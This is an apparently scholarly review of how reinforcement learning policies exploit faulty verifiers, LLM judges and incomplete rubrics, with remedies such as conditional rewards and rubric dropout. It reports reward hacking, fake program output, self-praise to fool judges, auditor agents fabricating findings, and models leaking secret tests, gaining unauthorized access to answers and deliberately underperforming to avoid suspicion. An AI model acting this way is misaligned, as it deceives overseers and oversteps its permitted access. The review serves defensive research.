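Researchers disagree about whether random errors only slow learning. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that a policy will eventually reach the same accuracy, while *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives a proof that it ends up worse. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to differences in training. Some developers penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, and a weaker reward then leaves it closer to that point. With a fixed training budget, slower learning also means a worse final policy.

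The effect of wrong rewards also varies between models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Errors that affect a whole group of attempts may do less harm than errors on single attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and measured roughly what share of the tests its programs passed. The best score was 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 when each group had a 10% chance of having all its test results reversed, and 0.864 when each attempt had that chance separately. One likely reason is that when all eight attempts in a group fail, reversing the whole group still gives eight equal scores and no training signal, while reversing one attempt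 gives a failure an advantage of +2.6. Most of the comparisons between types of error used only one or two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, which predicted whether each program would pass. The score rose from 0.487 before training to a best of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise found that the choice of judge affects the trained policy even when the rubric stays the same.

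Developers can use measured error rates to correct the training signal as well as the reported results. If a verifier accepts a fraction t of successes and a fraction f of failures, replacing each score r with (r − f)/(t − f) gives successes an expected score of 1 and failures an expected score of 0. This doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects the advantages themselves. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction improved results in mathematics by up to 6.7 points with real reward models. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to a judge that reads screenshots.

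### Errors the policy can trigger

These corrections assume that the policy can't influence when the verifier makes a mistake. If a judge passes any refund email that mentions a manager's approval, the policy can learn to mention it every time. The share of failures that the verifier accepts then rises toward 100%, and t − f falls toward zero.

Egashira and colleagues added faults to a correct verifier for decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting every correct answer written in English also mostly delayed it, because Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. False positives that the policy could trigger did lasting damage. OLMo3-7B reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, but only 64.3% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The policy could add that word and still do the arithmetic. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote fake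 program output instead of calculating, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

A verifier's error rate before training didn't predict how much it harmed the policy. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were slightly above or below the right one. A stricter version accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but it trained a worse policy.

Human review of a random sample can easily miss such a fault. If 1% of failed attempts contain the trigger early in training, a sample of 50 failures has a 60% chance of containing none. Audits during training have a better chance of finding it, because the policy produces the trigger more often as it learns.

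Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional correct scores could repair the damage. Using the correct verifier at one step in ten restored most of the learning in the milder cases, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. If people provided those scores, they would have to review 12,800 attempts for one step in ten, or 64,000 for every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

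## How training exploits the verifier

Egashira and colleagues planted simple faults in a verifier, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. Real judges and rubrics have less obvious faults, but a model can learn to exploit those during training too.

Suppose a rubric requires the refund email to give the true reason for the refund and the amount. One email gives only the reason, but the judge marks the criterion as met. This is a verifier failure, because the judge misapplied a sound criterion. Another email gives both, then adds six paragraphs of advice about kettles, some of it wrong. The judge correctly gives it full marks, because the rubric has no criterion about irrelevant or false advice. A more accurate judge would fix the first problem but not the second, which comes from the rubric.

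Researchers studied the general problem before rubrics became common as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and optimized policies against smaller models trained to imitate it. As optimization continued, the scores the policies received from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

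### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from the *RubricHub* collection. They did two runs on each subject, one with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge, and kept all other settings the same.

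A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, but its verdicts had no effect on training. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's must therefore come from differences in judging, not from the rubric.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with the panel's majority verdicts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. These are percentages of all criteria, so the false positive rates, which are percentages of unmet criteria only, must be higher.

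Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in each subject. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, meaning those it had marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint and now marked as met. They calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

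If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a weight of 8, the rate is 40%. This is a conservative estimate, because a credit counts as wrong only if every judge on the panel rejects it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
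| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The starting rates look high for judges that agree with the panel on most criteria, partly because the measure excludes criteria whose verdict didn't change. A judge may reject a borderline criterion at one checkpoint and accept it at the next, which counts as a wrong new credit even if the policy hasn't learned anything. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the starting level.

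The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, so wrong credits make up a larger share of the total. But training also increased the number of wrong credits, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The problem also occurred with larger policies. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

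HealthBench scores, which came from neither the training judge nor the panel, showed a similar difference. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was 0.316 at the last checkpoint and still rising. Goel and colleagues saw a similar divergence when they trained a model to write research plans.

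GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so they didn't reveal the problem. GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak judges.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

To find out what the policies were exploiting, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about why the training judge was wrong. Grouping these sentences produced three main types of error, illustrated below with the refund email.

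| Type of error | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the reason and the amount, but the email gives only the reason |
| The judge credits something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the email to say that the kettle arrived broken, but the email only apologizes "for the trouble" |
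| The judge accepts something related but not specific enough | 29.4% | The criterion requires the date by which the money will arrive, but the email only says that refunds take time |

In the most common subtype, which made up 32.9% of the cases, the criterion required two elements and the answer contained only one. In another 21.1%, the judge checked only whether the answer was about the right topic.

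The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. The mix also changed little between subjects or during training. This suggests that the errors come from how language models check written criteria in general, and that a stronger judge makes the same types of errors less often. However, GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so its descriptions may favor the panel's side of a disagreement.

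These errors let vague answers earn reward. If a judge checks only whether an answer is on topic, a policy can earn credit by mentioning many relevant subjects without making a precise claim about any of them.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how much the policy's writing changes when it is given the rubric.

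At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 test questions with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. A program then calculates how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubrics:

gap = average of [log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given the question and rubric)] / number of tokens

Here P is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so hiding the rubric makes each token about 74% as likely, on average. If training teaches the policy what good answers usually contain, the policy will write more of that content without seeing the rubric, and the gap will move toward zero. If training only teaches the policy to exploit the judge, the gap should stop narrowing.

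With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then leveled off or widened. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the last checkpoint. In each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two measures that rise and then level off together will correlate strongly.

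The timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use the gap's peak to choose roughly where to stop training, though 100 steps is a wide margin in a medical run with a peak at step 200.

A more serious limit is that the signal uses answers written with the rubric as its standard. If the rubric leaves out something important, the policy can move steadily toward that standard while its answers get worse. This seems to have happened in the runs with the strong judge.

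### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

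The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. They also rated each answer without the rubric, from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
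| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model covered more points, but its answers were longer and contained more mistakes. All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes.

A separate comparison found the same problem in all four runs, though the losses were smaller after training with the strong judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

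One likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something unwanted is absent made up only 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

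This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts that an answer should contain but not all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added about 13 points to a reward out of 100, and the fall subtracted only about 0.2.

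The answers also became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more claims. The other criteria showed no such relationship.

This may also help explain why leaving negative criteria out of training raised the HealthBench score by three points in *RubricHub*. HealthBench gives most of its weight to required content, so it may measure little of the harm done by training without negative criteria.

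### How far to trust the reversal

The evidence for this second failure depends on models judging other models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts, and its members reached macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, about as high as the agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. But that check covered only verdicts on individual criteria, so it doesn't show that physicians would also prefer the original model's answers.

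The panel may also have exaggerated the reversal. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges tend to penalize padding. Ratings for conciseness fell by far the most, and the lack of conciseness may have lowered the judges' ratings of the other qualities. The rise in incorrect claims is harder to explain this way.

The explanation based on presence criteria also rests only on a correlation. To test it, a developer would have to train policies on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give to errors and unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this experiment but didn't run it. They trained each combination of subject and judge only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

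### Adding a known bias to a judge

In ordinary training, it's hard to tell which of a judge's faults the policy has exploited, because a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this formula:

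training reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

An ordinary judge gives the clean score from the rubric. A second judge checks for one of four features unrelated to the rubric: certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. b is 1 if the answer has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench, with one added bias per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the clean score leveled off or fell while the training reward kept rising. The two exceptions were the bias for blessings on VerInstruct and the bias for layout on HealthBench. These features may have been too rare in answers to those tasks for the policy to learn them before the run ended.

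GRPO can magnify even a small bias, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If eight refund emails deserve the same score but one gets a bonus for self-praise, that email's advantage is the same whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.01. A small bonus matters less when the emails also differ in quality.

### Why some biases take longer to find

Wang and colleagues defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which two measures both passed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

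Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the feature already appeared more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun, using an *odds ratio*:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in failed answers

Suppose 20 of 100 good emails and 10 of 100 bad ones use a certain word. The odds are 20/80 and 10/90, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

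| Added bias on VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Onset of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Particular layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Praise of the answer itself | 0.53 | Step 478 |

In the three HealthBench runs with exploitation, onset also came earlier when the ratio was higher: the ratios were 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57, and the onsets were at steps 68, 91 and 460. When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, so the policy soon uses it often enough to collect the bonus. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just six runs. If the pattern holds, the biases exploited first are those that favor the features most like good work, such as extra detail in a report.

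A low odds ratio only delayed exploitation. The odds of self-praise appearing in a successful VerInstruct answer were about half those for a failed one, but the policy still learned to use it. A judge can therefore look safe in a short trial run when a longer one would expose its bias.

Once the policy had found a feature, its use of that feature usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The layout on VerInstruct was the exception, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

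Exploitation also reduced the policy's gains from training. The table shows scores on a strict instruction-following test for the policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench scores for those trained on HealthBench.

| Training | Instruction-following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
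| Bonus for a particular layout | 27.3 | No exploitation |
| Bonus for blessings | No exploitation | 43.2 |

Four of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained model. The other two improved on HealthBench, but by less than they would have without the bias.

Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, often did not detect the damage. The VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward some of the same features. If so, a developer who checks a policy with a similar judge could think it has improved when it has only learned to exploit the verifier.

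CHERRL's biases are probably easier to exploit than natural ones, because the bonus is large and doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. The clean judge also has its own biases. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it occurs in practice.

### Agents that learn to report false results

The experiments above used single written answers. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found similar behavior in agents that carry out investigations. AI companies use auditing agents to question a new model over many turns and report any harmful or unintended behavior. These agents produce a set of findings, much like an office research agent's report.

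Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor and first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One scored how concerning the target model's behavior was. The other was a yes-or-no reward for investigating models with a hidden behavior planted in their instructions. The auditors exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they hadn't established.

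Training also changed the agents' strategies, which Rosu and Wang studied by grouping 81,000 test transcripts. Auditors trained with the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative, while those trained on the concern score often pressured the target model into confessing. A judge can take such a confession as strong evidence even if the target only said what the auditor was pushing it to say. Comparing two investigations of the same target proved more robust, but Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare.

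Lù and colleagues found that judges of web agents often accept an agent's false claim that it completed the task. If training used those verdicts as rewards, agents would learn to make such claims more often.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme version in a toy experiment with a small chatbot. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9 with no criteria, and GRPO used the score as the reward. The 60 runs ended very differently, but one outcome was a model that announced a "complete and well-structured draft" and gave itself full marks. An office agent could similarly earn a higher reward by describing a workbook as fully checked, if its judge reads the closing message more carefully than the formulas.

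Agents can also leave out bad news. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs routinely downplay problems to score well, though this is a researcher's general assessment, not a measurement. In the refund task, an agent might mention the refund and the email but not the spreadsheet row it failed to add.

Some agents attack the scoring system itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases from developers and outside testers. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another case, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who audited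 only perfect scores would have missed this attempt.

### Do models learn to please graders in general?

Each of these behaviors could be a separate habit that happens to score well. A policy can learn to write long answers without having learned that a judge exists. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it, which Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call *reward-seeking*. This would be harder to detect than a fixed habit, because the model would behave well whenever it expected the grader to reward good behavior.

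Asking the model or reading its reasoning isn't a reliable check. Models can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and some recognize that they are being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader would reward, and it treated the choice as a test and sided with the users.

Their method instead changes what the model believes about its grader:

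1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one behavior and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority can be the users or the developer's leadership.
2. A second set of documents reverses the two preferences.
3. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them.
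4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the difference in their behavior shows which authority the model follows.

The opposing preferences are essential because in early tests with one authority at a time, models often assumed the others wanted the same thing. A model told that the grader likes a certain coding style might use it to please the grader, or because it assumes users like it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version followed.

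They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had safety training. In one programming task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader preferred finished work | Broke it when the grader preferred honesty | Difference |
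|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred. The late version therefore mostly followed the grader in both cases. Its 9% rate shows that it could keep the promise when it expected honesty to earn the reward.

Percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%, so the main results use log-odds:

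log-odds gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the rate of a behavior when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is the rate when the grader prefers the opposite. For the broken promises, the gap grows from about 0.7 early in training to about 4.2 late in training.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model's average tendency to follow the grader rose during training, though the trend varied in strength. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model didn't become more responsive to everything in the documents.

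Learning to exploit one verifier may also make a model more likely to follow graders in general. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to exploit a faulty judge of office work could have a similar effect, but these experiments covered only programming and didn't use rubrics.

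Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the distinction grows during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model earned some of its reward by using that representation.

### Varied training and a failed replication

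Reinforcement learning might favor reward-seeking because reward-seeking works on many kinds of task. Suppose a policy trains on 100 kinds of office task, each with a different weakness in its rubric. A trick that exploits one of these weaknesses gets reinforced in about 1% of training. Working out what the judge will check can help on all 100 kinds, so training may reinforce it far more often, even if the policy rarely does it at first.

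*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. The argument depends on transfer, meaning that reinforcing reward-seeking on one task also makes it more likely on others.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favors reward-seeking. If it does, rubric training may be especially prone to reward-seeking, because the criteria change with every task but the same judge often applies them all. A policy that learns the judge's general preferences can use them on any task that judge grades.

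So far, the experimental evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project. Olmo 3 was also trained differently from o3, so both results could be correct. Still, the Olmo 3 result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

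## Making verifiers harder to exploit

A policy exploits whatever its verifier gets wrong. Each remedy below removes a kind of error, reduces the reward for exploiting it, or shows the developer that exploitation has begun.

### Making the reward conditional

Suppose half the reward for the refund task comes from four program checks: one correct refund, no other changes to the shop's records, a correct spreadsheet row and the right email address. The other half is a judge's score for the email, from 0 to 1:

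R = 0.5 × share of program checks passed + 0.5 × judge's score

One agent writes an excellent email but never issues the refund. Another does everything correctly but writes a clumsy email.

| Attempt | Program checks passed | Judge's score | Plain sum | Refund required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent email, no refund | 3 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Correct refund, clumsy email | 4 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

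With the plain sum, GRPO favors the agent that sent no money. Making the refund a required condition, as we did earlier for partial credit, fixes this because an agent that doesn't issue the refund gets zero reward, however good its email is. But an agent that issues the refund can still exploit the judge for the remaining points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use such conditions for questions about images. Wherever possible, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on the other criteria. The reward is:

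R = m × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ)

Here sᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ its weight. The multiplier m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit, or if the answer breaks a format rule, for example by mixing languages. Otherwise m is 1.

The design also hides the correct values from the extracting model, and hides the image from both that model and the judge, because they might otherwise supply an answer that the policy never gave. Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 faulty answers, 250 of each type. The table shows how often the verifier gave undeserved credit.

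| Verifier | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only ordinary answers would see no reason to choose the full design. Even the full design gave undeserved credit to 18% of the deliberate attacks.

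Training with the method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 77.7–78.2, depending on the training data. Training with ordinary answer-checking rewards gave 76.4–77.4. The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the conditions contributed.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested strictness more directly by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and measuring how often its answers met every criterion. The rate was 51.4% before training, 53.6% after training on the fraction of criteria met, and 58.1% after training on an all-or-nothing reward. This measure favors the all-or-nothing reward, which uses the same standard. On instructions spread over several turns of conversation, the fractional reward did better (64.4% against 56.4%).

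### Hiding the agent's own account

Judges of recorded attempts often believe an agent's false claim that it has finished. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce system that operates a computer mainly by running code, prevents this by using a separate checker that doesn't see the agent's account. When the main agent declares a task finished, the checker receives only the user's request and access to the machine. It can read files and query applications, but it isn't given the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, or the expected values.

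The checker has to find its evidence in the file or application that the request names. In one calendar task, a file in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the calendar itself had only eight, so the checker rejected the work. The agent can then fix the fault and try again, for up to three rounds.

With this check, StateAct completed 26.9% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks out of 108. The checker's final verdicts on the 105 tasks that reached it were much less impressive:

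| Final verdict | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The checker accepted 68 of the 76 imperfect results. If its verdicts were training rewards, 71% of the rewarded attempts would be failures. One minus the sum of the two error rates is only 0.07. These numbers somewhat understate the checker's value because they leave out faults that the agent repaired after an earlier rejection.

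Most of the 68 wrongly accepted results had wrong values or other reasoning errors. The checker works from the same sources as the agent, and without the expected values it tends to repeat the agent's misreading. Yang and colleagues judged that the checker should have caught only 14 of these errors, such as work saved in the wrong place. Hiding the agent's account from the checker stops the agent from persuading it, but someone still has to supply the expected values.

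### Penalizing known tricks

Early in their experiments, He and colleagues noticed that the policy had started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving higher scores. They added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence. When they removed these criteria, the policy tended to write such remarks or overlong answers again. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

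They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with o3-mini. They found the untrained judge easier to exploit, again basing this on examples.

Extra criteria are easy to add, but they cover only tricks that someone has already noticed. A policy that no longer praises itself could still end its response with a list of checks it never made. RubricArmor's attacks can find some of these gaps before training.

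### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many requests, so the policy can earn the same points every time by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All attempts at the same task share the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

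Suppose one email beats its group's average by four points on a single criterion, and another beats it by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both emails keep an average lead of two points. But the first email's lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore gives a noisier reward to answers that rely on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

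They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the policy's answers on separate medical and scientific benchmarks. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
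| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice with a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. One run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The largest model's science gains are harder to dismiss as variation between runs because they are bigger, but they come from single runs.

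Removing criteria at random often leaves a near-copy of a dropped criterion in place. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The medical setting that produced the 2.8-point gain was tested twice, and in the other pair of runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower. Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

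### Training the rubric's author alongside the policy

DR Tulu updates its rubrics during training, but the model that writes the new criteria stays the same. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, trains that model too. The current policy writes several answers to a request, the rubric writer reads them and produces weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a fixed judge applies those criteria.

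The rubric writer earns a reward for criteria that separate the answers:

separation reward = weighted average of v(1 − v)

Here v is the share of answers that meet a criterion, so the reward favors criteria that split the answers evenly, as DR Tulu's ranking does. But a criterion that only the worse half of the answers meet splits them just as evenly. The rubric writer therefore gets a second reward when its criteria correctly rank another set of answers whose order is known. It doesn't see those answers when it writes the criteria. Once the rubric writer has improved, the policy trains on its rubrics, and the cycle can repeat.

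The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Language models graded the answers.

| Source of rewards | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5 | 9.0 | 57.8 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 | 10.3 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model | 58.5 | 15.7 | 61.6 |
| DynamicRubric, 8-billion-parameter rubric writer | 67.1 | 21.0 | 64.3 |

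In a second round, training with the updated rubric writer produced a better policy than training with the old one. WeChat now uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in its search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live test, the model increased the number of searches and the time users spent. Neither increase proves that the answers were better, since people also search again when an answer doesn't help them.

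The judge's mistakes stay the same from round to round, so the policy can learn to exploit them over time. The ranked answers can also become outdated as the policy improves, so WeChat refreshes them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) likewise trains both models, dividing the updates between them according to how informative the rewards are.

### Limiting drift and judging the best answers

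Many developers penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting model. Training then maximizes:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

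With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1.0 gains about 2.7 times as much probability as one that scores 0.9, and nearly 150 times as much as one that scores 0.5. The highest-scoring answers therefore dominate training. If they score highest because of a false promise, the policy learns to make false promises. Raising β to 1 reduces these factors to 1.1 and 1.6 but holds back real improvements just as much.

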